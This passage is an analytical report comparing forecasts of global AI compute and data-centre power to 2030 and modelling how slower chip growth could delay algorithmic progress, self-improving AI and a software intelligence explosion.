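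Dean expected packaging and high-bandwidth memory to limit chip output over that period. TSMC planned to expand packaging 1.6-fold a year, and SK Hynix expected similar growth in demand for its memory. Each had expanded 2.5-fold in 2024, so Dean thought both would grow faster than this and assumed that capacity would double every year. He then divided this growth rate by 1.2 because newer packages and taller memory stacks are harder to make. On these assumptions, chip output, measured in silicon area, would grow about 1.65-fold a year.

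Better chips supply the rest of the growth. Dean continued Epoch AI's trend of 1.35-fold yearly gains in performance per unit of chip area, and checked it against Nvidia's product plans. He expected a Rubin chip to be six times as fast as an H100 with 2.4 times as much silicon. That is 2.5 times the performance per unit of area in three years, or about 1.36-fold a year. Multiplying the two factors gives the growth in computing power:

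1.65 × 1.35 ≈ 2.2

| Year | Chips made (millions of H100-sized chips) | Computing power made (millions of H100-equivalents) | Stock at year's end (millions of H100-equivalents) | Power (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5.5 | 5 | 8.5 | 9 |
| 2025 | 9 | 11 | 18 | 15 |
| 2026 | 16 | 25 | 40 | 29 |
| 2027 | 25 | 60 | 100 | 62 |

The stock grows 2.5-fold in 2027, slightly faster than before, because Dean expected AI companies to use their own models to design specialised chips that year. He also expected the leading company's share of the world's compute to grow about 1.5-fold a year. The leading company's compute would therefore grow 3.4-fold a year (2.25 × 1.5) and reach about 10 GW by December 2027.

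In this forecast, wafer supply doesn't limit AI chip production until after 2027. Dean estimated that AI chips used at most 3% of TSMC's 3 and 5 nm capacity in 2023, so AI companies could keep taking wafers from other customers for several years. Once there were no more wafers to take, he expected growth in chip output to fall from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year.

The AI Futures Project's spreadsheet reaches 435 GW by 2030, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* (2026), part of a later scenario about Europe's place in AI. That total is hard to reconcile with Dean's wafer limit. In his table, the industry adds 33 GW in 2027. If additions then grew by 25% a year, the stock would be about 219 GW at the end of 2030. Power per unit of chip area also rises by about 20% a year in the table, which would bring the total to about 297 GW. To reach 435 GW, additions would have to grow by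 more than 80% a year from 2028 to 2030. The 435 GW figure therefore seems to continue the fast trend, with little or no effect from the wafer limit.

### Europe 2031: growth slows from 2026

Europe 2031 starts from the AI Futures Project's work but expects slower growth. Compute grew 3.4-fold a year in the past and about 2.2-fold a year by mid-2026. Europe 2031 expects this to slow to 1.25-fold a year by 2031, mainly because the supply of EUV tools is limited. It projects that the stock of compute will rise from about 30 GW at the start of 2026 to 373 GW in 2031. An earlier draft also gives 300 GW for 2030 and attributes that figure to a newer, then-unpublished AI Futures Project forecast.

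The table fits a smooth path through these numbers. The values for 2027 to 2029 are interpolations.

| End of year | Stock (GW) | Added that year (GW) | Growth factor of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 30 | – | – |
| 2026 | 66 | 36 | 2.2 |
| 2027 | 114 | 48 | 1.7 |
| 2028 | 169 | 55 | 1.5 |
| 2029 | 231 | 62 | 1.4 |
| 2030 | 300 | 69 | 1.3 |
| 2031 | 373 | 73 | 1.24 |

In the forecast, the industry adds twice as much compute in 2031 as in 2026, even though the growth rate of the total stock drops sharply. But annual additions grow by only about 11% a year after 2027, while the number of EUV tools should grow by 17–26% a year under ASML's plans. If EUV tools were the only limit, the forecast would be too low.

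Europe 2031 checks its total against EUV capacity. It assumes about 700 tools by 2031, which could make enough chips for 780–870 GW between 2026 and 2031. If half of that capacity went to AI, it would supply 390–430 GW, slightly more than the forecast. But the half is an assumption, and whether EUV limits growth depends on it. At three quarters, the tools could supply 585–650 GW, far more than the forecast needs. The estimate also dates from June, a month before ASML announced its larger expansion plans. Memory and packaging shortages could still justify the forecast's lower total. Europe 2031 mentions both, but it doesn't estimate how fast the supply of either can grow.

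The 300 GW figure is best treated as second-hand, because the AI Futures Project does not appear to have published the newer forecast separately. Posts on its blog from December 2025 to October 2026 include a forecast of Chinese progress in lithography but none of world compute. The project's next big scenario, which *AI 2040* announced in July 2026, is a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) from 2030 to 2040, so its path for compute would not describe an unrestricted build-out.

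### Europe's industrial mobilisation

Europe 2031 also has an epilogue, called an "industrial mobilisation scenario" in the draft, in which Europe decides in 2026 to build much more compute. Europe aims for 15% of the world's AI compute by 2031, compared with slightly more than 5% in the default scenario. In the longer run, it aims for a share close to its share of the world economy, roughly 25%.

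Even the default scenario in Europe 2031 has capacity growing by about 60% a year, from about 2 GW at the end of 2026 to almost 21 GW by 2031. The forecast counts existing and announced data centres and assumes that developers will finish most of the announced projects, which is optimistic given the delays in the United States.

Mobilisation would take Europe to about 56 GW (15% of 373 GW). Its compute would have to nearly double every year for five years. Large sites take several years to build, so Europe 2031 expects most of the extra 35 GW to open in 2030 and 2031. That is about 17 GW a year more than in the default, close to the 20 GW that SemiAnalysis's Dylan Patel expected the whole United States to add in 2026. The extra capacity would use former industrial sites with large grid connections, hydropower in the Nordic countries, nuclear power in France and solar power in Spain and Portugal.

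World compute is the same in both futures. Europe 2031 assumes that chipmakers are already producing almost as much as they can, so Europe's additional chips are ones that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. The American share of world compute falls by about nine percentage points and the Chinese share by about 1.5. Mobilisation would therefore ease a European shortage but not prevent a global one. It could raise the world total only if shortages of sites and power were also limiting the use of chips elsewhere and Europe could connect new sites faster. Europe 2031 describes this as possible but leaves uncertain how large the effect would be and whether it would be positive.

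Winning those chips from other countries would also be expensive. Frederike argues in *Europe 2031 is a bet, not a forecast* that Europe starts behind its competitors on electricity prices, grid access and permits, so American cloud companies would want substantial concessions before building there. Europe can use its own policies to add sites and power, but not to increase the supply of chips.

### Epoch AI: each tenfold increase takes longer to build

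The forecasts above assume a limit on how much suppliers can produce in a year. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that longer lead times would also slow AI companies. Investors won't spend hundreds of billions of dollars at once when the returns are so uncertain. They prefer to fund expansion in steps and see how much money each step makes before deciding on the next. Larger steps take longer to build, so investors wait longer to see those results.

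| What the company needs | Value of its compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Its own chips | $30 million–1 billion | About 0.5 years |
| A data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre and power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major fab upgrade | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

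Epoch AI concludes that every tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the lead time. A straight line fitted to the midpoints of the rows gives almost exactly that figure, but leaving out the last row reduces it to about nine months. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the assumption that a company with $300 billion of compute has to wait for a new fab.

That assumption is debatable. TSMC builds fabs for many customers and starts some fabs years before any single company orders the chips. A rich company can also outbid others for existing wafers. But if all AI companies grew together, they would compete for the same chips and need new fabs much sooner.

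Epoch AI applies the rule to OpenAI, which had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025. That stock was growing about 2.2-fold a year and would reach $1 trillion around 2030 at that rate. Longer lead times would delay this to around 2035.

A delay of five years may seem too long, since going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes fewer than two tenfold steps:

log₁₀(1,000 / 15) ≈ 1.8

If the company waited for the additional lead time only once, it would lose 1.8 years and reach $1 trillion in 2032. But in Epoch AI's calculation the delays accumulate, because each round of growth starts only after the previous one ends. A simple model gives almost the same dates. In this model, each round multiplies compute by 2.2, and a round took a year in 2025. Later rounds take a year plus the extra lead time at their scale. The average extra lead time is about two months in the first round and a year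 and a half in the fifth.

| Growth in compute ($ billion) | Time for this round (years) | Date reached with longer lead times | Date reached without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 33 | 1.2 | Autumn 2026 | Mid-2026 |
| 33 to 73 | 1.5 | Early 2028 | Mid-2027 |
| 73 to 160 | 1.9 | Start of 2030 | Mid-2028 |
| 160 to 351 | 2.2 | Spring 2032 | Mid-2029 |
| 351 to 773 | 2.5 | Autumn 2034 | Mid-2030 |
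| 773 to 1,000 | 0.9 | Autumn 2035 | Autumn 2030 |

The total delay is nearly five years, although the lead time never grows by more than 1.8 years. By the fifth round, growth slows from 2.2-fold to about 1.4-fold a year.

Epoch AI's main estimate is that lead times rise by a year per tenfold increase, but in a caveat it uses eight months and says the rise might be only four. In the model above, eight months would move the trillion-dollar cluster to early 2034 and four months to mid-2032.

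The argument is weaker if investors don't wait for each round of investment to pay off. A company that orders its next data centre while the last one is still being built loses much less time. Epoch AI also notes that better evidence about the economic value of AI could let investors decide before a new model is in use, and that developers can apply for permits before they have funding. With enough political will, governments could also pay for a much faster build-out.

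### Forecasts that start from spending

*The AI Power Surge*, published in early 2025 by the Washington think tank CSIS, sets no limit on the supply of AI compute. It gives three possible lengths for the boom that followed ChatGPT, each based on a historical precedent. A boom like the Second Industrial Revolution, when electricity and cheap steel transformed production, would last at least eight years. One like the spread of personal computers would last five years, until 2028. One like the dot-com boom would last two years and was already ending when the paper was published.

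CSIS projects investment for each case, then converts it into chips and the chips into power. It assumes that the cost of an H100-equivalent falls by 48% a year and the power it needs by about a quarter. In the case with the longest boom, American purchases rise from 2.9 million H100-equivalents in 2024 to 159 million in 2030. The power needed for generative AI in the United States grows by about 66% a year, from 4 GW in 2024 to about 84 GW by 2030. Cumulative spending reaches $2.35 trillion.

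CSIS checks whether this is possible only after making the projection. It estimates that interest and depreciation would reach $430 billion a year in 2030, which the American economy could bear. The chips would take 15–50% of TSMC's total capacity, which CSIS considers plausible. Power is its greatest concern, because 84 GW is about as much as the whole Texas grid supplied at its peak in 2024. But the model doesn't adjust the forecast for these constraints. If the grid could connect only 50 GW, the projection for 2030 would still be 84 GW. The figure is therefore a projection of demand for compute in a long boom, which CSIS has not shown that supply can meet.

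*Thoughts on the AI buildout*, by Patel and Dean, similarly describes two paths, one in which AI investment crashes around 2029 and one in which it keeps accelerating. In the second, AI automation makes the economy grow by 30% in 2035. The leading company adds 1 GW a week in 2036, and AI worldwide uses twice as much electricity as the United States now generates. Neither path includes a ramp limit on supply. Patel and Dean convert spending into gigawatts and assume that chips keep improving, but slightly more slowly than in the past. They use the paths to explore what would have to be true for each to happen, and don't claim that either is likely.

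Consultants' forecasts also begin with demand. Bain's *How can we meet AI's insatiable demand for compute power* (2025) forecasts that the world will need up to 200 GW by 2030, half of it in the United States. *Sovereign AI* (Schaubroeck, 2026) gives McKinsey's February 2026 figures for data centres of all kinds, which grow from 82 GW in 2025 to about 170, 220 or 300 GW in 2030, depending on whether growth is constrained, continues or accelerates. AI accounts for about 70% of the 2030 capacity, or roughly 154 GW in the middle case. These figures cover only computing equipment, so cooling and other overhead would raise the 154 GW to about 185–230 GW.

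McKinsey treats American growth to 2030 as fairly certain in all three of its national scenarios, but its highest worldwide figure for that year is almost twice its lowest. American growth is probably less certain than McKinsey suggests, unless nearly all the uncertainty lies outside the United States.

The International Energy Agency (IEA) has a Lift-Off case, in which companies adopt AI faster and supply chains hold up better, and a Headwinds case, in which adoption is slower and bottlenecks are worse. Supply and demand both differ between the cases, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of a ramp limit. The cases also measure electricity use by all data centres. Fudan University, citing IEA work, puts this at about 1,200 terawatt-hours in 2035, an average of 137 GW. Converting that figure into AI compute would require knowing AI's share of the total and how heavily its chips are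 used on average.

### The forecasts side by side

Only the first three rows describe the world's AI compute in gigawatts.

| Forecast | Date | Quantity | Assumption about the ramp | Result for 2030 | Obstacle to comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dean (*AI 2027*) | April 2025 | AI compute, world | Chip output grows 1.65-fold a year to 2027, then about 1.25-fold | 435 GW, from the project's spreadsheet | Low estimate of power per chip |
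| Europe 2031 | June 2026 | AI compute, world | Growth of the stock falls from 2.2-fold to 1.25-fold by 2031 | About 300 GW, from the draft | 2030 figure is second-hand |
| Bain | 2025 | Compute requirements, world | None, forecasts demand | Up to 200 GW | Demand may exceed supply |
| McKinsey, in Schaubroeck | February 2026 | All data centres, world | Constrained, continued or accelerated growth | 170, 220 or 300 GW | Includes other computing, leaves out cooling |
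| CSIS, longest boom | Early 2025 | Generative AI, US | None, investment keeps growing | 84 GW | US only |
| *Thoughts on the AI buildout* | 2025 | New AI capacity | None, investment sets the pace | 66 GW added in 2030 for $2 trillion | Flow, not stock |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | One company's compute, in dollars | Lead time grows by a year per tenfold increase | About $0.2 trillion, from the model above | One company, no gigawatts |
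| IEA, Lift-Off and Headwinds | April 2025 | Electricity, all data centres | Adoption and bottlenecks change together | No figure for AI compute | Energy, not capacity |

Patel and Dean's 66 GW is the capacity that $2 trillion buys in one year. This is close to the roughly 69 GW that Europe 2031's path adds in 2030, so comparing the 66 GW with 300 GW would wrongly make Patel and Dean look pessimistic.

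### How the older forecasts have done

By the end of 2025, *AI 2027*'s compute forecast was accurate about chips and wrong about power.

| End of 2025 | Dean's forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World AI compute | 18 million H100-equivalents | About 21 million |
| Power | 15 GW | About 30 GW |
| Leading company's compute | About 1.6 million H100-equivalents | 1.7 million (1.3–2.2 million) |
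| AI's share of 3–5 nm wafers | About 12% | About 12% |

The 21 million is a rough figure, calculated by counting each of Epoch AI's 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips as about 2.5 H100s and treating those chips together as 40% of the world's AI computing power. Of the leading company's two figures, one is 9% of Dean's world total and the other is the estimate for OpenAI in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Dean's wafer share is his 3% figure for 2023, doubled twice.

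The power figures differ so much because Dean assumed that each H100-equivalent in use in 2025 needed about 0.75 kilowatts, while the later estimates imply about 1.4. Part of the difference comes from how much of the data centre each figure covers. Dean allowed 1 kilowatt for an H100 and its share of the data centre, whereas Epoch AI's method gives 1.75.

The AI Futures Project seems to have lowered its expectations by more than the drop of about a third in its 2030 forecast, from 435 GW to 300 GW. The older forecast mistakenly started from 15 GW in 2025 instead of the actual 30 GW, so it assumed that compute would nearly double every year. The same growth from 30 GW would reach about 870 GW in 2030, while reaching 300 GW takes growth of only 58% a year.

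World compute has grown faster than Dean assumed. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, reports growth of 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and Epoch AI later measured 2.6-fold growth in a year. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, satellite images indicate that the power capacity of data centres built specifically for AI more than tripled in 18 months, slightly more than doubling each year.

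Dean was right about packaging. Industry estimates show that capacity grew about 1.9-fold in both 2025 and 2026, close to the doubling he assumed before allowing for difficulty. But he misjudged when wafers would become scarce. AI's share of 3 to 5 nm wafers rose as he expected, but most new AI chips moved to 3 nm, and TSMC ran short of 3 nm capacity in 2026.

Epoch AI's lead-time slowdown hasn't appeared yet. In the model above, OpenAI's compute grows slightly less than twofold in the first year. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the previous year's spending, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. OpenAI also expects its data-centre capacity to grow from 1.9 GW in 2025 to "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Reaching 12 GW would mean growing 2.5-fold a year, only slightly slower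 than the threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. These are plans, but they suggest that OpenAI isn't waiting for each round to pay off before it orders the next.

At least one large site is also ahead of the schedule Epoch AI used. In 2025, Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion data centre to pass 1.5 GW in late 2029 or 2030, but its *Frontier data center power* now lists 1.676 GW there for January 2028. The lead-time argument could still prove right later, because no company has yet reached the $300 billion at which Epoch AI expects new fabs to be necessary.

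The boom has already outlasted CSIS's two-year case. Its longest case, which looked aggressive in early 2025, now roughly matches what would be spent if investment stopped growing. Patel and Dean put American AI capex at $400 billion a year in 2025. At that rate, spending from 2025 to 2030 would total $2.4 trillion, slightly more than the $2.35 trillion in CSIS's longest case. The comparison isn't exact, because CSIS counts only generative AI.

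### The date when fast growth ends

Most of the spread between forecasts comes from how long they assume fast growth will last. Every row of the table assumes that AI compute was 30 GW at the end of 2025 and that yearly additions first grow 1.86-fold a year, the recent rate in gigawatts. Growth in additions then drops to 25% a year, about the rate at which new EUV tools might allow chip output to grow. Only the date of the slowdown differs between rows.

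| Last year of fast growth | AI compute at the end of 2030 (GW) |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 172 |
| 2026 | 242 |
| 2027 | 332 |
| 2028 | 444 |
| 2029 | 567 |
| No slowdown by 2030 | 668 |

Moving the slowdown by three years covers the range from Bain's 200 GW to the older AI Futures figure of 435 GW. Each additional year of fast growth adds roughly 70 to 120 GW. The growth rate after the slowdown matters less. If fast growth ends in 2027, growth of 15% a year afterwards gives about 295 GW and 35% gives about 374 GW, a change of around 40 GW in either direction.

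Dean and Europe 2031 expect the slowdown when wafers or EUV tools run short, while CSIS and Patel and Dean expect it when investors lose interest. The slowdown will start when either of these happens, so a forecast that models only supply or only spending will tend to put it too late.

The best supply-side evidence suggests that growth will slow after about 2027, when estimates by Chiam and colleagues imply that AI will have few 3 nm wafers left to take from phones and PCs. If growth does slow after 2027, the table shows about 330 GW at the end of 2030, fairly close to the 300 GW in the draft of Europe 2031.

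## Would slower growth of compute slow AI progress?

Slower growth of compute would probably slow AI progress, but the leading developers could delay the effect for about three years by taking a larger share of the world's chips and using more of them for training. Better algorithms would make up for some of the missing compute, but researchers disagree about how much, because finding them takes compute too.

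### From chips to capability

A model's capability depends largely on how much computation goes into training it and how efficiently the algorithms use that computation. Researchers call the product of the two effective compute. For a developer's largest model, it depends on four factors:

effective compute = world compute × developer's share × fraction spent on training × algorithmic efficiency

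A ramp limit slows the growth of the first factor. The developer can respond by raising its share and the fraction it uses for training, but neither can exceed 100%, so these gains eventually stop. Algorithmic efficiency can keep rising for much longer.

### A larger share of the world's chips

Much of the world's AI compute still goes to other uses, such as recommending videos and adverts or running smaller developers' models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s were running at the end of 2025, assuming buyers took three months to install them. The table shows Epoch AI's September 2026 estimates for five developers as shares of that total.

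| Developer | Compute, end of 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% |

OpenAI's compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world total tripled in 2025. Epoch AI expected a similar difference in 2026, with OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute again growing about fourfold.

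Suppose a ramp limit slows growth in the world's compute to a doubling each year, but OpenAI and Anthropic, which together have 18% of it, want to triple theirs. For every 100 units in the world at the start of a year, they have 18 and need 54 by the end, so they must get 36 of the 100 new units.

| Year | Share at the start | Share of new compute needed | Share at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 36% | 27% |
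| 2 | 27% | 54% | 41% |
| 3 | 41% | 81% | 61% |
| 4 | 61% | 122% | – |

They can triple their compute for three years. In the fourth, even all the world's new chips would not be enough. A developer with a starting share s has a share of

s × 1.5^t

after t years, and it can triple again only if that share is below 50%. OpenAI alone could keep tripling for four years, but all five developers together could do so for only one. The result also depends on how many chips are running. If installation takes six months instead of three, OpenAI and Anthropic already have about 24% of the total and can triple for only two years.

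After that, a developer can grow its compute faster than the world total only by taking over chips that others already use. Anthropic did this in 2026 when it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its competitor xAI. But long contracts cover much of the world's compute, so buying out the current users could be very expensive.

Price may become an obstacle sooner. In a Dwarkesh Podcast episode recorded in August 2026 (*Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*), SemiAnalysis's Dylan Patel estimated that Anthropic and OpenAI would take about 30% of new compute in 2026 and 40–50% in 2027, slightly less than the table requires. He thinks they would have to pay $25–50 million a year per megawatt to take 70% or more in 2028, compared with the usual $10–15 million.

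### From serving users to training

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference, which mostly means serving users. Moving all of its inference compute to R&D would have doubled its R&D compute, but OpenAI would have lost its income from users. A company that triples its compute every year achieves the same doubling in less than eight months through growth.

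A smaller shift is more realistic. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel estimated that a typical developer uses 50% of its compute for research, 10% for developing the models it releases and 40% for inference. Cutting inference to 30% would increase the compute for research and model development by a sixth, equivalent to less than two months of growth. It would also be costly. Patel estimates that Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million a year from each megawatt of inference.

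Patel nevertheless believes that developers have begun to move compute from users to research, because they expect better models to be worth more than today's sales. He points out that Anthropic's compute kept growing in 2026 after its revenue growth had levelled off. This is weak evidence, since revenue growth could also have levelled off because Anthropic was holding back its best models, as Patel himself says. Developers can't move some inference compute, since they may not control the chips that cloud companies use to serve their models, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

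A developer can gain much more by moving compute from experiments to its largest training run. According to Patel, Anthropic trained its Mythos model on less than 200 megawatts for about two months, a small part of the compute it had. In 2025, Epoch AI thought this shift could let developers keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another one to two years, even if their total compute grew only 2.2-fold a year. If training starts at 10% of the total, it reaches 23% after one year and 52% after two. A third year at that rate would require more compute than the developer has.

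### Better algorithms

If algorithmic efficiency triples in a year, a developer needs only a third as much compute to train an equally capable model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that efficiency improves two- to sixfold a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates 3.5-fold, with a 95% interval of about 1.9-fold to 37-fold. Estimates vary so much partly because developers rarely publish the details of their best models.

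Some of this progress may depend on more compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that a handful of innovations that work better at larger scales could account for much of the measured gain. A developer whose training runs stopped growing would get less from them. The article also suggests that most of the progress may come from better training data rather than better algorithms.

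### Can the largest models keep growing until 2030?

The Safety Report concludes that limits on chip production are significant but unlikely to stop the training compute of the largest models from growing at its current rate until 2030, if investment continues. It estimates that rate at about fivefold a year, which would mean that the largest model of 2030 uses about 10,000 times as much training compute as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The report cites a study that found chip production could support 100,000 times as much as GPT-4 used.

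This conclusion is plausible even with a fairly strict ramp limit, because it concerns only the largest models. If OpenAI raised its share of world compute from 11% to 50%, it would have 4.5 times as much compute as it gets from growth in the world total. Raising the fraction it spends on its largest training run from 10% to 50% would multiply that run by another 5, or about 23 in all. If world compute doubles each year, a training run that grows fivefold uses up this reserve by a factor of 2.5 a year:

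ln 23 / ln 2.5 ≈ 3.4 years

The reserve lasts until spring 2029, counting from the end of 2025. If world compute continues to grow 2.6-fold a year, the reserve lasts until late 2030. But only one developer could use the whole reserve, and it would have to coordinate chips at many sites in a single training run. It would also have much less compute left for experiments.

### Fewer experiments

Researchers use most of their compute to test ideas, such as a new model design or a different mix of training data. Epoch AI argues that if compute grows more slowly, developers will have to run fewer or smaller experiments, so they will find fewer improvements. The table compares the cases, assuming algorithmic efficiency now improves threefold a year.

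| Case | Training compute, growth a year | Algorithmic efficiency, growth a year | Effective compute, growth a year | Time to grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent growth | 5-fold | 3-fold | 15-fold | 2.6 years |
| Only compute slows | 2-fold | 3-fold | 6-fold | 3.9 years |
| Algorithms slow in proportion | 2-fold | 1.6-fold | 3.2-fold | 5.9 years |

Slower chip growth alone delays the thousandfold increase by 1.3 years. If it slows algorithmic progress too, the delay is 3.3 years.

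Whitfill and colleagues apply the same idea to the time horizon, a measure from the AI testing organisation METR. It is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that an AI model completes half the time. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In their model, algorithmic progress depends only on compute for experiments, and after a short adjustment it follows the rule

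growth of algorithmic efficiency = (λ/β) × growth of experiment compute

where λ measures how much extra experiments help and β how quickly new ideas get harder to find. They cite an estimate of about 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. Slower compute growth therefore reduces progress both through smaller training runs and through fewer discoveries. If a company's compute grew twofold a year instead of fourfold, which is half the exponential rate, its time horizon would double every 14 months instead of every seven.

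Whitfill and colleagues combined their model with OpenAI's own 2025 forecast of its spending on compute, in which growth slows from about 2028. In the resulting projection, AI reaches a one-month time horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80% success rate, the slowdown delays the same milestone by seven years. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, because halving compute growth still cuts growth in the time horizon by about 45%.

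They also checked part of the model on two families of language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, models differ in training compute but use nearly the same methods. Time horizons rose steadily with training compute over about four orders of magnitude, and a single slope explained about 91% of the variation. The check supports the link between training compute and capability, but it can't show whether running fewer experiments slows the discovery of better algorithms, because methods barely vary within each family.

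More recent measurements fit the model less well. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a doubling time of four to seven months. OpenAI's compute has recently grown fourfold a year, slightly faster than the roughly 3.3-fold implied by the 2018–2025 trend. According to the model, that should have shortened the doubling time from seven months to about six. If the true figure is closer to four, something other than compute growth has sped up progress.

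### A hardware limit on self-improving AI

AI's own contribution to research could be one such cause. AI systems already write code and run experiments for the companies that develop them, and better systems could speed up the work on their successors. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models when this feedback becomes self-amplifying. Each advance makes AI more useful for research, but also leaves harder problems for the next advance. The model compares the two effects:

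R = χa / σ

Here, a is how strongly better AI raises research productivity, χ is the fraction of that gain that reaches the next generation of AI, and σ is how quickly research gets harder. A small improvement leads to larger ones later if R is above 1, and its effect fades if R is below 1. More compute can speed up research without changing R.

Burtsev then asks what happens if software improves faster than the hardware needed to run it. The inputs are all illustrative assumptions:

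- Superintelligence needs 100 times as much compute as artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad competence across many kinds of work.
- Physical compute grows at a continuous rate of 0.25 a year, or about 28% a year.
- When software first reaches AGI, the world has 8, 2 or 0.75 times as much compute as AGI needs. Burtsev calls this ratio headroom.
- Without a hardware limit, software takes 11.8 years to get from AGI to superintelligence.

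The time until there is enough hardware for superintelligence is

ln(100 / headroom) / 0.25

With a headroom of 8, the hardware is ready after 10.1 years, before the software, so there is no delay. With a headroom of 2, the hardware takes 15.6 years, and superintelligence arrives 3.8 years late. With a headroom of 0.75, AGI is also delayed, by about a year, and superintelligence arrives almost eight years late.

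Growth of 28% a year is much slower than recent growth in computing power. It is also slower than the roughly 75% that more efficient chips would eventually allow if the gigawatts installed each year grew by only 25%. The next table applies Burtsev's formula to three growth rates, with a headroom of 2. The rows are Burtsev's scenarios of weak, moderate and strong feedback, and the other columns give the delay to superintelligence.

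| Time software needs from AGI to superintelligence | Compute grows 1.28-fold a year | 1.75-fold | 2.6-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.8 years | 3.8 years | None | None |
| 2.7 years | 13.0 years | 4.3 years | 1.4 years |
| 0.45 years | 15.2 years | 6.5 years | 3.6 years |

A ramp limit causes the longest delays when software improves fastest. When feedback is weak, industry has time to build the hardware, but no realistic build-out could increase compute fiftyfold in less than six months. The delay also depends on the assumption that superintelligence needs 100 times as much compute as AGI. If it needed only twice as much, a headroom of 2 would be enough from the start.

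### Could software outrun the hardware limit?

Better software could reduce the need for new hardware. Tadepalli considers an extreme case, a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating without adding chips or human researchers.

In Tadepalli's model, this requires AI to become both more efficient, so that the same chips do more research, and more capable, so that it can take over more of the tasks that people still do. With only efficiency gains, the remaining human tasks would limit research, and with only capability gains, the same compute would have to cover more and more tasks.

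Each kind of progress needs a return above 1, meaning that doubling the total research effort so far must more than double the gain. Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for capability, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22, and 1.07 for efficiency, with an interval of 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations overall, in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

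An explosion could also make AI far more efficient before it ran out of improvements. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, from the research group Forethought, assumes that efficiency could rise by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after AI has automated AI research. Burtsev's hundredfold increase in compute is only two orders of magnitude, but it is meant to allow for better algorithms already. If Forethought is right, Burtsev therefore probably greatly overestimates the need for hardware.

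The 49% probably overstates the chance of an explosion, because Tadepalli's model counts only the compute that runs AI researchers, not the compute they would need for experiments and for training new models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) names both as possible bottlenecks.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* sets out the argument about experiments with a standard economic formula. If C is compute for experiments and L is research labour, including AI researchers, the pace of progress is

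pace = (½ C^ρ + ½ L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

when both inputs have equal weight and start at 1. A negative ρ means that neither can fully replace the other. With ρ at −0.2, even unlimited labour speeds up progress by a factor of only 2^5, or 32, close to Forethought's figure of about 30. With ρ at −1, the maximum is 2. A thirtyfold increase would still transform AI development, but a twofold one would not.

Estimates of how well labour can replace compute contradict each other. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) used data from four leading AI companies between 2014 and 2024. Labour replaces compute easily in its basic model, but barely at all in a second model, which assumes that experiments must grow along with the largest AI models.

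*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* finds that allowing for compute bottlenecks cuts the return on research effort to about a third. A cut of that size would lower Tadepalli's efficiency estimate from 1.07 to about 0.36 and bring even the top of the interval below 1. The comparison is rough because the two calculations measure research effort differently.

A LessWrong commenter on *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* argues that the strict formula fits history poorly. Compute for experiments has varied by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, and research labour by only three or four. If compute was the scarce input at the start, labour could well be the scarce one now, and large numbers of AI researchers would then help a lot.

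### Evidence that could settle the question

The most direct test would be to give research teams at an AI company randomly chosen compute budgets and compare what they discover. If teams with a tenth of the compute found nearly as many useful improvements, a ramp limit on chips would barely slow algorithmic progress. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes this experiment, along with studies that separate the effect of better data from that of better algorithms.

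The test would also have to check whether the discoveries work in large models. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* identifies this as a key point of disagreement. If improvements found on small models carry over to large ones, AI researchers could make many discoveries with little compute. If the most important improvements appear only at large scale, the researchers would have to wait for more chips.

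Better measurements of efficiency would help too. Tadepalli calculates that knowing how fast efficiency improves would remove 45% of the uncertainty about an explosion, more than all the model's other inputs combined.

Chinese developers offer some evidence. Patel says on the Dwarkesh Podcast that most of the leading ones have no more than 100 to 200 megawatts of compute, yet their models don't seem far behind. They may have found good algorithms with few experiments, but they can also copy methods that richer companies discovered with many more chips.

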